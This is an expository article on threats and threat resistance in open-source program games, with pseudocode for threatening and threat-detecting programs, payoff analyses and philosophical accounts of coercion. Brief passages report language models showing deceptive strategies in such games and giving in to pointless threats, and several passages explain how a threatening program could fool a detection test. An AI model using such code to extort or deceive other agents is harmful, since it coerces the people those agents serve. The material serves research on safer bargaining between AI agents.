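# Threatening and threat-resistant programs in open-source games

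## Games played by programs that read each other

In an open-source game, also called a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses an action on the player's behalf. Each program receives the other's source code, and the two chosen actions determine what both players get. Game theory usually treats a player's reasoning as hidden from the opponent, but in a program game it is visible. This can allow two selfish players to cooperate when they otherwise could not. It also lends itself to extortion, because a program can openly include an instruction to harm the other player unless that player gives something up.

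The obvious players are software agents that trade or bargain for their owners, but researchers apply the idea more widely. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the whole area open-source game theory and includes a company that reads another company's bylaws. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) adds smart contracts (agreements that run as code) and prompts that people write for language models to interpret. Language models can also write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models play such games and saw both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerge.

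### From actions to programs

Any ordinary game with players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff for every combination of actions can serve as the base for a program game. In the program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. If player 1 submits program P and player 2 submits program Q, then player 1's action is P(Q), which is what P returns when given the text of Q, and player 2's action is Q(P). The players receive the base game's payoffs for that pair of actions.

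*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by changing only their own program. It is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions. In an ordinary game, a player who considers a different action holds the opponent's action fixed. Here the player holds the opponent's *program* fixed, and that program may well act differently after reading the player's new one.

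In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's move. With the payoffs used in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (4 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). So both defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

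Now suppose that each player submits this program:

*If the other program's code equals mine, cooperate; else defect.*

The two programs have the same text, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair of identical programs is a program equilibrium.

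Each player here has made a believable conditional commitment: "I will cooperate with you if you are bound in the same way." A spoken promise would not be enough, because a player who expects the other to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting. By submitting the program, however, a player gives up the chance to defect against a copy, and the opponent's program can check this by reading the code.

Tennenholtz traced the trick to John von Neumann's idea from the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The economists Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already described the construction, in 1984 and 1988 respectively. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, set out a "machine game" in which each player's machine receives a description of the opponent's machine, and showed that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this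 game. He also explained how a program like the one above can compare anything with its own full text when that text has to contain the comparison. The program stores part of its code as a quotation and rebuilds the rest from it. Programmers call self-reproducing code of this kind a quine. Many later papers simply assume that every program has access to its own source code.

The condition needs to concern the other side's code rather than its action, because commitments that depend on each other's actions can fail to determine an outcome. If both players commit to "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments, and nothing determines which occurs. In other cases, no outcome satisfies both commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of two shops that each advertise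 a television at $500 and vow to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. The paper's remedy is to let each commitment respond only to the other commitment, which is a fixed text, and to require a definite response to every text the other side might submit.

The same paper has a version without computers, in which a divorcing couple faces a Prisoner's Dilemma and each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are aggressive with everyone. Flexible lawyers, who behave roughly like the code-comparison program, cooperate with each other and are aggressive with everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. If the lawyers know each other's type and their fees are negligible, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does.

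If programs cooperate only when their texts match, two programmers who have the same idea but lay out their code differently will end up with programs that defect against each other, which is why Cooper and colleagues call such equilibria extremely fragile. A less fragile program works out what the other will do, either by simulating it (running its code) or by searching for a proof about its behaviour. Two programs that examine each other in this way could run for ever, so programmers must ensure that they halt, for instance by making them skip the simulation with some small probability or by capping the length of the proofs they search for.

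### A game with a demand in it

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain from the commitment. In the demand game, a small example with payoffs invented for illustration, one player would like to use commitment against the other. The target has something the threatener wants and either concedes it or refuses. The threatener either punishes the target or spares it. For example, a criminal has locked a firm's files. The firm either pays or refuses, and the criminal either destroys the files or leaves them intact. Destroying them takes effort and adds to the risk of arrest. Each cell gives the threatener's payoff first and the target's second.

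| | Threatener spares | Threatener punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Target refuses** | 0, 0 | −5, −10 |
| **Target concedes** | 4, −4 | −1, −14 |

All the payoffs in the table come from four numbers. If the target concedes, the threatener gains g = 4 and the target loses c = 4. If the threatener punishes, the target loses h = 10 and the threatener loses k = 5. In the bottom right cell both happen, so the threatener gets 4 − 5 = −1 and the target gets −4 − 10 = −14.

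In the plain game, both players choose at the same moment and neither can read anything. If the target refuses, the threatener gets 0 by sparing and −5 by punishing. If the target concedes, the threatener gets 4 by sparing and −1 by punishing. Punishing lowers the threatener's payoff by 5 in both cases and gains nothing, because the target's choice does not depend on it. Sparing therefore strictly dominates punishing, meaning it is better whatever the target does. Refusing likewise strictly dominates conceding, because conceding lowers the target's payoff by 4 whether or not the threatener punishes. The only equilibrium is therefore refuse and spare, with payoffs (0, 0). Randomizing does not add another, because putting any probability on a strictly dominated action lowers a player's expected payoff.

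Announcing the threat before the target chooses does not make it credible, because the announcement changes none of the payoffs. Suppose the threatener says "concede or I will punish you", the target answers, and the threatener then acts. If the target refuses, the threatener gets 0 by sparing the target and −5 by punishing, so it spares. A target who can work this out refuses. Raising the harm h from 10 to 1,000 makes no difference, because punishing would still lower the threatener's payoff by 5 and could no longer bring about a concession.

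### Binding oneself in code

Let the same two players submit programs instead. The threatener's owner submits this one, which simulates the target's program:

```
THREATENER(target_code):
    run target_code with THREATENER's code as its input,
        for a fixed number of steps
    if it returns "concede" in that time: return "spare"
    otherwise: return "punish"
```

The target's owner submits a program that only compares texts:

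```
TARGET(threatener_code):
    if threatener_code equals THREATENER: return "concede"
    otherwise: return "refuse"
```

When the two programs play each other, TARGET recognizes THREATENER's code and concedes. THREATENER runs TARGET, predicts the concession and spares. The payoffs are (4, −4).

This pair is a program equilibrium. Against THREATENER, a target program gets −4 if it concedes within the step limit, −10 if it refuses, and −14 if it concedes too slowly, because it then both concedes and is punished. So the target's owner cannot improve on −4. The threatener's owner already gets 4, that player's highest possible payoff, and TARGET would refuse any other program, which would then earn at most 0.

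THREATENER in effect removes a cell from the table, the one where the target refuses and is spared. The target could count on that outcome before, but now it must choose between losing 4 and losing 10. The threatener's owner could not have removed that cell by talking, because after a refusal the owner would prefer to spare the target. The program commits its owner to punishing anyway, and the target's program can read this in THREATENER's code.

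Kalai and colleagues credit the economist Thomas Schelling, writing in 1956 and 1960, with the idea that a player can gain by using a commitment device. Their example is an agent sent to play on someone's behalf with instructions that nobody can revoke. A submitted program is such an agent. Unlike most human agents, it has instructions that the other side can inspect directly and that can depend on the instructions given to the other side's agent.

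The threatener also loses nothing by making this commitment against TARGET. Punishing would lose it 5, more than the 4 it gains from a concession, so a threatener that regularly had to punish would end up worse off. But against TARGET the punishing line of the code never runs. The threatener gains 4, and the target gives up 4 to avoid a punishment that would hurt both players badly. (In this example punishment always follows a refusal, but code can also punish with some stated probability.) The same mechanism operates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the code commits its owner to forgo a gain of 1 and both players come out ahead. In this game the code commits its owner to accept a loss of 5 if refused, and the result is a transfer of 4 from the target to the threatener, compared with the plain game.

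All this depends on two conditions that the rules of a program game guarantee. First, the threatener's owner must be unable to withdraw or edit the program after a refusal. Otherwise, the target faces someone who would rather save the 5 than carry out the threat. Second, the target's program must see the code that will run, because a target that cannot tell THREATENER from a program that always spares has no reason to treat the two differently. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call full transparency a strong assumption. They point out that in most practical settings players have only partial access to one another. For example, other agents may be able to query a deployed AI model without seeing its weights.

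Even where both conditions hold, readable code does not force the target to pay. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the base game in which no player randomizes is still an equilibrium of the program game when each player submits a program that ignores its input and always returns that player's action. In the demand game, these programs are "always refuse" and "always spare". Against a program that always refuses, the threatener gets 0 by sparing and −5 by punishing, whatever its own code. The game therefore has at least two program equilibria, one in which the threat works and one in which nobody makes it. Tennenholtz showed that program games allow a much wider range of equilibria.

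## What counts as a threat in a program

To resist threats, a target needs some way to tell THREATENER's code from a mortgage contract, although both have the form "if you do not pay, I will do something you dislike". Lenders, employers and courts all attach consequences to refusal, so if a target refused every such demand, its owner would soon lose a house or a job.

### A definition based on cost

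In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, Ellsberg analysed threats with a matrix like the one for the demand game, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He observed that carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, which makes the threat hard to believe. The threatener can make it more believable by putting up a forfeit, by leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, by seeming (or being) irrational, or by binding himself irrevocably, as a player does by submitting a program.

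The cost of carrying out a threat suggests a definition:

*A program threatens if, against a target that refuses, it takes an action that is worse for its own owner than another action it had available, and does so in order to change what targets do.*

THREATENER makes a threat, because its owner accepts −5 instead of 0 after a refusal so that targets who read the code will concede. Suppose instead that the criminal could sell the firm's files to a competitor for 7, so that punishing a refusal earned him 7 − 5 = 2. He would then sell them after a refusal whether or not he had expected the firm to pay, and telling the firm about this plan would be a warning rather than a threat. A firm that could not receive messages would be safe from a threat, since punishing it would achieve nothing, but it would still lose its files to the sale.

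If this criminal asks for 4 in return for *not* selling, he is making a promise, and keeping it costs him 2. The lecture notes *credible commitments* make the same distinction, since they say a threat leaves its maker worse off when it fails, and a promise when it succeeds.

Other writers define threats in similar ways. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) formally defines threats in games played move by move, and defines a Nash equilibrium in which nobody faces a threat. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a threatener as announcing that, unless it gets what it wants, it will harm the target by doing something it would otherwise have no interest in doing.

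Their wording requires harm to the target, but the definition above does not. It therefore counts "concede or I will spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas" as a threat, although the target loses nothing by refusing. The difference matters only for programs that sometimes give in to threats. In preliminary experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong language models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so they had to add instructions against it. They suspect that the models had seen few pointless threats in training. People who make threats probably have some reason to think that the target would mind. The experiments used models of the GPT-4 generation, and newer ones may do better.

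### Running the test on code

A target's program can check the first half of the definition by running the other program against REFUSER, a program that returns "refuse" whatever it reads:

```
IS_THREAT(program):
    run program with REFUSER's code as its input
    actual = what its owner gets from the action it returns
    best = the most its owner could get against a refusal
    if actual is less than best: return "threat"
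    otherwise: return "no threat"
```

REFUSER cannot concede, so an owner who cares only about this one game has no reason to accept less than the best available payoff against it. THREATENER punishes REFUSER and gets −5 when it could have gotten 0 by sparing it, so the test returns "threat". The test returns "no threat" for a program that always spares, which gets 0, and for the criminal with a buyer, whose payoff of 2 is the most he can get.

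The second half of the definition concerns the owner's purpose, which is not in the code. A program that punishes everyone, including targets that concede, fails the test even though it demands nothing. The tester can distinguish it from THREATENER with a second run against a program that always concedes, which THREATENER spares. But this only shows that THREATENER's action depends on the target's answer. A programming mistake or a grudge could produce the same behaviour without any aim of changing what anyone does.

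The test also needs payoffs, and the code may not contain them. A reader who sees the word "punish" in a program can't tell whether punishing lowers the owner's payoff by 5 or raises it by 2. Even a tester who knows the game's payoffs may not know what else is at stake. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets, who may want one of them to resist because punishing that one makes the other nineteen comply. With the payoffs of the demand game, he would give up 5 to secure up to 19 × 4 = 76. If the tester counts the 76, punishing becomes the extortionist's best action, and the test doesn't classify it as a threat. Under the definition it is still a threat, because the 76 comes entirely from changing what other targets do. The tester should therefore exclude such gains, but must first identify them.

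The definition refers to the owner's payoffs rather than the agent's because a threatener could hire an agent who enjoys punishing people, or build software that scores each punishment as a success. Punishing would then be the agent's best action, even though it still lowers the owner's payoff.

The test only requires running the program, so it can work on code that is too obscure to read. However, an obscure program may take longer to run than the tester can wait, and a single run shows only how it treats one target. A selective threatener reads the target's code first and threatens only if the target would concede, so it passes the test against REFUSER but extorts every target that would give in. The tester could try a bait program that concedes to THREATENER and refuses everyone else. A selective threatener that judges targets by how they answer THREATENER would threaten the bait and punish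 its refusal, but one that predicts how the target will answer the threatener's own code would not threaten it.

A threatener can also cheat by adding a line such as "if the target's code equals REFUSER, spare". The tester could respond by disguising REFUSER, or by using the target's real code as the input, since a threatener that spares that code gives up its threat. But the target's real code contains the test, so a threatener that simulates the target also simulates itself. If a step limit stops this loop, a threatener can hide its behaviour beyond the limit.

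### Hard cases

Suppose a loan contract says that the lender will take back a house if the borrower stops paying. If selling the house brings the lender 8 after costs and leaving the borrower in it brings nothing, repossession is the lender's best action against a borrower who cannot pay. The clause is then not a threat, and a borrower with a policy of refusing to pay would only lose the house. The same clause becomes a threat if the house has lost so much value that repossessing it costs the lender 2 overall, and the lender does it to keep other borrowers paying. A borrower who knows nothing about the housing market cannot tell whether the clause is a threat.

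**Rejecting low offers.** In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say 10, and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder's program rejects any offer below 5. Against a proposer who will not offer more than 4, it gets 0, although accepting would bring 4. It does this to attract better offers, so it threatens under the definition. But a proposer's program that always offers 4 also threatens. Against a responder who will never take less than 5, it gets 0, although offering 5 would have left it with 5. The same problem arises in trade generally. *The game theory of blackmail* points out that each side can threaten to call off the deal unless it gets better terms. Identifying the threatener requires a view about which split is fair, which is covered in the discussion of programs that give in some of the time.

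Some people call a declared policy of refusing all threats a threat itself, and the definition supports them. Against a program that punishes every refusal, a program that always refuses gets −10, whereas conceding would get it −4. Its owner accepts this loss of 6 to discourage threateners. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise count a commitment never to give in among the strategies that harm the other player. One can reply that the threatener can spare the target and get 0, the same as if it had made no demand. Whether the refuser harms the threatener then depends on whether one compares this 0 with the outcome without a demand or with the 4 the threatener hoped for.

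Keeping a thief in prison costs the state money, and if the state does it only to deter theft, the law is a threat under the definition. Ellsberg would agree, since he regarded influencing choices by threats as coercion, whether it is called blackmail or deterrence. If prison also stops the thief from committing thefts that would cost more than the imprisonment, the state would imprison the thief even if this deterred nobody, so the law is not a threat. A citizen's program that refused all threats would therefore need information about these costs to determine which laws to obey.

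Suppose the firm finds a box wired to its files, labelled "pay 4 or lose everything". Nobody is watching the box or can reprogram it. If the criminal built it to extort money, it is his program and it threatens, even if he has since died. If the box is a faulty backup system that behaves in the same way, no owner chose the behaviour for a purpose, and it is a hazard like a flood. Kiener reports in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that almost all theorists require a person or group to do the coercing, rather than mere circumstances. The two boxes could run identical code and differ only in their history. Whether the firm should pay is a separate dispute, which belongs with the case for refusing every threat.

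**Extortion by reward.** *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes an extortionist who punishes nobody. He demands a fee from one player and threatens to pay another player to do something that harms the first if the fee isn't paid. In an invented example, a shop earns 5 on Sundays if its rival closes and 1 if the rival opens. The rival earns 3 by closing and 2 by opening, so it closes. An outsider commits to paying the rival 2 for opening unless the shop pays him 3. If the shop declines, the rival opens because it then gets 2 + 2 = 4, and the shop drops from 5 to 1. Paying the fee leaves the shop with 5 − 3 = 2, so it pays.

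When the shop pays, the outsider collects 3 and never has to hand over the reward. Here the reward must be more than 1 to change the rival's mind, and the fee must be less than 4 for the shop to prefer paying it. Ramírez and colleagues call the scheme non-coercive because it relies on a reward, but they stress that the commitment must be binding, since the extortionist has no rational incentive to pay the reward after a refusal. Paying it anyway is the cost that the definition requires. If the shop will never give in, the outsider's program gives away 2 and gains nothing except the effect on other shops that might pay. An ordinary offer of payment is not a threat by the same test, because someone who offers to buy a holiday and is refused keeps the money.

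### Worse off than what?

Several of these verdicts depend on what the parties were entitled to expect if nobody had made a demand. Philosophers call this the baseline, and most of their discussion of it goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Scott Anderson sets out Nozick's account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In simplified form, one person coerces another if he credibly claims that he will attach an unwelcome consequence to some action, and the other avoids the action partly for that reason. This definition covers only successful coercion, whereas a target's program has to recognise a threat before choosing a response.

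Wording alone cannot distinguish threats from offers, because a robber and a salesman can both say "I will do this if and only if you do that." As Anderson explains, the usual method is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline, meaning what would normally happen. A passerby who keeps her valuables normally comes to no harm, so the robber is making a threat if he would hurt her for refusing. The salesman is making an offer, because a customer who refuses to pay for a holiday simply doesn't get one, as would normally happen.

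Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean what people predict or what they have a right to, and Nozick gave an example in which the two differ. An owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how he ought to be treated. Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide in every case, but Anderson objects that customers would prefer free electricity, so cutting off people who do not pay their bills would become a coercive threat.

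In the slave case, there is no threat under the cost-based definition if the owner enjoys the beatings, because beating a slave who refuses the task is then the owner's best action. This result is useful to the slave, since it means that a reputation for refusing will not stop the beatings. It is also uncomfortable, because it leaves out the wrong the owner is doing, which is what most people mean when they say he is threatening the slave.

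Philosophers disagree about whether any baseline can avoid moral judgement. Alan Wertheimer holds that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he *ought* to be. Kiener explains the appeal of such views by comparing an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you", which seems coercive, with one who says "do your job or I will fire you", which does not. The difference appears to be a moral one. Berman, a legal scholar, instead considers whether the threatened act is permissible. He holds that a threat to do something permissible is ordinarily bargaining and a threat to do something impermissible is ordinarily extortion, though he allows exceptions, including nuclear deterrence.

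On the other side, Kiener cites a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer may be entirely in the right but still seems to be coercing the gunman. Defenders of neutral accounts add that moral ones risk circularity, since people often want to know whether an act was coercive in order to decide whether it was wrong. David Zimmerman's neutral baseline is the situation the recipient would be in without special interference by the proposer. Someone who offers a castaway a pittance for his labour makes an ordinary offer, unless he also stops the castaway from building a boat.

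For programs, a natural candidate for the neutral baseline is the equilibrium of the plain game, which for the demand game is the single outcome (0, 0). Punishment leaves the target with −10, below its baseline, while a refusal still lets the threatener get its baseline of 0. If the definition also requires harm relative to this baseline, THREATENER still threatens, but the unconditional refuser no longer does. Ramírez and colleagues similarly require that the extortionist's payment leave the victim worse off than in the equilibrium of the original game, and they consider only games with a single equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

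Computing this baseline requires no moral judgement, but adopting it may still amount to making one. Suppose the target stole what it refuses to hand over from the threatener. The payoffs, and therefore the equilibrium, can be the same as before, so the rightful owner counts as the threatener when he attaches a penalty that reduces payoffs to his demand. Zimmerman's castaway raises the same difficulty, because a game that begins after the boats have gone treats their absence as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* mentions that even Wertheimer accepts several baselines and lets the choice depend on what is at issue. On that view, the plain equilibrium is a reasonable baseline for a program that only has to determine whether refusing will remove the incentive to punish, but a poor one for judging who is in the right.

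In bargaining, the candidate fails for a simpler reason. The ultimatum game has an equilibrium for every division of the 10, because if the responder rejects anything less than a given share, the proposer does best to offer exactly that share. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, so the two can't always be told apart by payoffs alone. Programmers then have to choose a baseline, and may choose different ones. If one player's program treats any offer below 5 as a threat, the other treats any demand for more than 4 as a threat, and both refuse all threats, each gets nothing.

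## Punishing with a stated probability

THREATENER punishes every refusal. Its owner could instead submit a program that punishes only some refusals and lets a random draw decide which:

```
RANDOM_THREATENER(target_code, r):
    p = 0.5
    run target_code with RANDOM_THREATENER's code as its input,
        for a fixed number of steps
    if it returns "concede" in that time: return "spare"
    if r is less than p: return "punish"
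    otherwise: return "spare"
```

Here r is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and neither player knows its value in advance. It falls below 0.5 half the time, so a target that refuses has a 50% chance of being punished. The target can read this probability, p, in the code.

The program still makes a threat under the cost-based definition, because after each refusal its owner receives 2.5 less on average than with a program that always spares. It is also an *unselective* threatener, because it makes the same threat to every target, including those certain to refuse. It runs the target's code only to determine the target's answer, not to decide whether to threaten.

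### How high the probability must be

A target that refuses suffers the harm h = 10 with probability p, so its expected loss is ph = 10p. Conceding costs it c = 4 for certain. The target therefore does better by conceding if

ph > c, or equivalently p > c/h = 4/10 = 0.4.

If p is 0.3, the target loses 3 on average by refusing, which is less than the 4 demanded, so it refuses. If p is 0.5, it would lose 5 on average, so it concedes. A smaller demand needs a smaller probability, so a criminal who asked for 1 would only need p above 0.1. If the harm were less than the demand, even certain punishment would not make the target concede.

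Each refusal lowers the threatener's payoff by pk = 5p on average. This is 2 at the threshold of p = 0.4, compared with 5 if punishment is certain.

Now suppose the owner uses the program against many targets and a share s of them concede. The owner gains g = 4 from each of these and loses pk on average from each of the others, so the average payoff per target is sg − (1 − s)pk. This is positive if

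s > pk/(g + pk).

| Punishment probability p | Target's expected loss from refusing | Threatener's expected loss from a refusal | Share of targets that must concede for the threat to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | (refusing is better for the target) |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.385 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.556 |

With p just above 0.4, the threatener makes a profit if slightly more than a third of the targets give in. With certain punishment, it needs more than five in nine. (A target that concedes only some of the time can use the break-even share as a cap on how often it does so.)

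A low p reduces the threatener's expected loss from a refusal, but it also reduces the target's. A firm that wants a reputation for never paying gives up an average of 5 − 4 = 1 by refusing when p is 0.5, and 10 − 4 = 6 when punishment is certain. A low p also leaves less room for error. The threatener has to estimate c and h from outside, and Ellsberg thought successful blackmail was an art rather than a matter of logic because such estimates are subjective. If the files are worth only 8 to the firm, the threshold is 0.5, and the firm will refuse a threatener who chose 0.41.

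Targets also differ, and a threatener may do better to let some refuse than to raise p enough to make them concede. Suppose that out of ten targets, five would lose 10 from punishment, one would lose only 5, and four never concede. With p just above 0.4, the first five concede and the other five refuse, so the threatener gets about 5 × 4 − 5 × 2 = 10. Raising p above 4/5 = 0.8 would make the sixth target concede too, but the threatener would then get only about 6 × 4 − 4 × 4 = 8, because each of the four remaining refusals would reduce its payoff by about 4 instead of 2.

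*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar result for a firm that audits people who game its decision rules. A firm that must use the same audit rate for everyone deters those with the most to lose from being caught, and usually finds it too expensive to deter the rest. Unlike a threatener, who loses payoff only when a target refuses, the firm pays for audits even when everyone follows the rules.

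### Why not threaten certain punishment?

If every target conceded, the threatener could set p = 1 without losing anything. Schelling (1980) therefore asks, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, why anyone would make what he calls a fractional threat, one that the threatener carries out only with some probability.

His main answer is that threats sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to their size. The threatener may misjudge what the target wants, or the target may not understand the threat, may have already committed to refusing, or may be unable to comply. Readable code makes misunderstandings less likely, but a threat will still fail against a firm that has no money or whose program refuses regardless of the code it reads.

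Suppose half of all targets refuse for such reasons. In the demand game, certain punishment gives the threatener an expected payoff of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5 per target, while punishing with probability p = 0.5 gives it 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.75. Any p between 0.4 and 0.8 gives a positive expected payoff. If more than two thirds of targets refuse, no probability is high enough to persuade the others and still low enough to keep the expected payoff positive. Schelling derives the same two limits in more general notation.

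He admits that treating the failure rate as independent of p is a special assumption. It fits a population of burglars in which some steal for money and respond to the odds of prison, while others steal for fun and cannot be deterred. If burglars instead differ by degree in how easily they are deterred, a higher probability deters more of them, and the threatener has to weigh the extra concessions against the greater loss from each refusal, as in the example with ten targets.

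A lottery can also stand in for a smaller punishment. Destroying all the files with probability 0.5 has the same expected payoffs as certainly destroying half of them, if destroying half would lower the firm's payoff by 5 and the criminal's by 2.5. In practice, though, destroying half the files might carry the same risk of arrest as destroying all of them, in which case the lottery would give the criminal a smaller expected loss.

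Schelling's other reason for a fractional threat is that the threatener may carry it out by accident, like a guard dog that bites a visitor who had permission to enter. RANDOM_THREATENER would do this if a target's program conceded correctly but ran past the step limit. Suppose it mistakes one concession in five for a refusal. A target that tries to concede then expects to lose 4 + 0.2 × 10p = 4 + 2p, while one that refuses still expects to lose 10p, so p has to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.4 to make conceding the better choice. The threatener also has a reason to keep p low, because even if every target tries to concede, it loses 0.2 × 5p = p on average to mistakes.

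### Threats that leave something to chance

Saying "I *may* punish you" normally weakens a threat, because it suggests that the speaker is not committed. Schelling describes an exception, the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener doesn't fully control the outcome. His main example is a crisis between nuclear powers. Neither side wants a general war, but each escalation raises the chance that a false alarm, a panicking officer or a mechanical failure will start one. A country can therefore pressure its opponent by making the situation more dangerous for both.

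A passenger who says "row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" is hard to believe. If he starts rocking the boat, it might tip even if he doesn't want it to, so the other passenger has a reason to row.

RANDOM_THREATENER also takes the final decision away from its owner, but the owner has designed the random process and chosen the odds. In Schelling's crises, the risk comes from outside and both sides have to guess its size. To raise that risk, a government has to do something dangerous, such as sending troops. It can't just announce that it was 2% ready for war yesterday and is 7% ready today. A program's owner can raise the risk by changing one number before submitting the program.

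In both cases, the threat remains credible even if someone who refuses escapes punishment. Schelling compares this to Russian roulette, which is no safer for someone who has survived a round. If RANDOM_THREATENER spares a firm that refused, the next firm can read the same code and faces the same 50% risk. THREATENER, by contrast, would lose all credibility if it spared even one firm that refused.

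Schelling also imagines something closer to a program, a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. The other side knows the odds, and nobody can stop the box until the other side meets the demands. Unlike RANDOM_THREATENER, which draws once after a refusal, the box exposes both sides to danger from the moment someone switches it on. Schelling concludes that the daily probability has to be small, since otherwise the war may start before the other side has time to comply.

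Repeated draws also change the target's expected losses. Suppose a box in the demand game punishes the target with a probability of 10% per day. The target loses 4 if it concedes at once, and an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 if it waits a day and then concedes. If it never concedes, it will eventually be punished. So if the target gains nothing from delay and believes that nobody can stop the box, it should concede immediately, although a single draw at 10% would not have made it concede. The same holds for any daily probability above zero. But the threatener saves less than with a single draw, because it will eventually lose the full 5 if the target never concedes.

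Schelling adds that such a box may be less risky the more automatic it is, since the opponent then has less reason to hold out to test the threatener's nerve. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons, hypothesising that automated launch systems make threats more credible to their targets but also make people expect more accidents.

### Checking the draw

A target that reads "p = 0.5" must still check that refusing carries a 50% risk of punishment. This is easy if the code is clear. If the code is obscure, the target can run it many times and count the punishments, but the resulting estimate may be too imprecise to distinguish p = 0.38 from p = 0.42. The test IS_THREAT relies on a single run, so it would miss RANDOM_THREATENER half the time. It would have to compare average payoffs instead.

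Cooper and colleagues model a randomizing program as a deterministic one that receives random numbers as an extra input, as RANDOM_THREATENER receives r. Anyone who simulates such a program can choose those numbers. The target can try r = 0.1 and see a punishment, then try r = 0.9 and see none. This reveals the program's rule, but not how the real r will be generated. If the owner's computer only supplies numbers above 0.5, the program never punishes anyone, even though its code states p accurately. The target must therefore inspect the source of the numbers as well as the code.

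No general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its action depends on the random input, so Cooper and colleagues instead check whether the program *accesses* that input. A program that never does so is not running a lottery, even if its comments describe one.

As with THREATENER, the owner must be unable to cancel the punishment. With a lottery, the owner must also be unable to redraw. Suppose the owner can secretly draw once more if the first draw comes out as "punish". The program then punishes only if both draws fall below 0.5, which happens with probability 0.25. The expected loss from refusing drops from 5 to 2.5, and a target that knows about the second draw refuses.

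Lotteries also make this kind of cheating harder to detect. A single unpunished refusal exposes a program that is supposed to punish every time, but RANDOM_THREATENER may leave a refusal unpunished just because it drew a high number. Observers would need a longer record, such as ten unpunished refusals in a row, which a program that really punishes with p = 0.5 would produce about one time in a thousand.

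Most software generates "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and anyone who knows both can calculate the results in advance. A target that can do this can predict whether the threatener will punish a refusal, and it concedes only if so. With p = 0.5, such a target concedes half the time, so the threatener collects 2 on average instead of 4.

This removes the advantage of a low p. On average, the threatener collects 4p from each target that responds to incentives and still loses 5p on each that always refuses. Both amounts are proportional to p, so the break-even share is 5/9 for every p, the same as when punishment is certain.

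The program could avoid several of these problems by taking r from a public lottery held after the target has answered. Neither side could predict or choose the number. The target would still have to check that the owner cannot switch the program off after seeing the result.

### Knowing the odds but not the outcome

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies the difference between simulation that reveals a program's odds and simulation that predicts its actual move. In the model, Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can give up a small part of her payoff to simulate it before she acts. If the robot plays rock-paper-scissors with equal odds, knowing the odds doesn't help her, but predicting its move lets her win every time. If Bob himself picks at random among three robots that each play one fixed move,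 either kind of simulation reveals the move.

The random draw therefore has to happen inside the submitted program, after the target has fixed its answer. If the owner instead tosses a coin before submitting either THREATENER or a program that always spares, the target can read which one was submitted and no longer faces a lottery.

Kovařík and colleagues also show how a player who can commit to a probability of cooperating will choose it. In their trust game, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it defects, it keeps her money. Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but Alice would still gain on average by lending to one that cooperates 99% of the time, so he is tempted to keep lowering the rate until it reaches five sixths, where her expected gain is zero. But then she cannot recover the cost of simulating the robot,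 so she stops simulating it. Bob then has no reason to submit a cooperative robot, and in equilibrium Alice does not lend.

A threatener who lowers p to just above 0.4 does the same thing. The target loses about 4 whether it concedes or refuses, so it would gain almost nothing by paying to read the code. If the threatener expects nobody to read the code, it has no reason to include a threat. Program games avoid this problem by making the code free to read.

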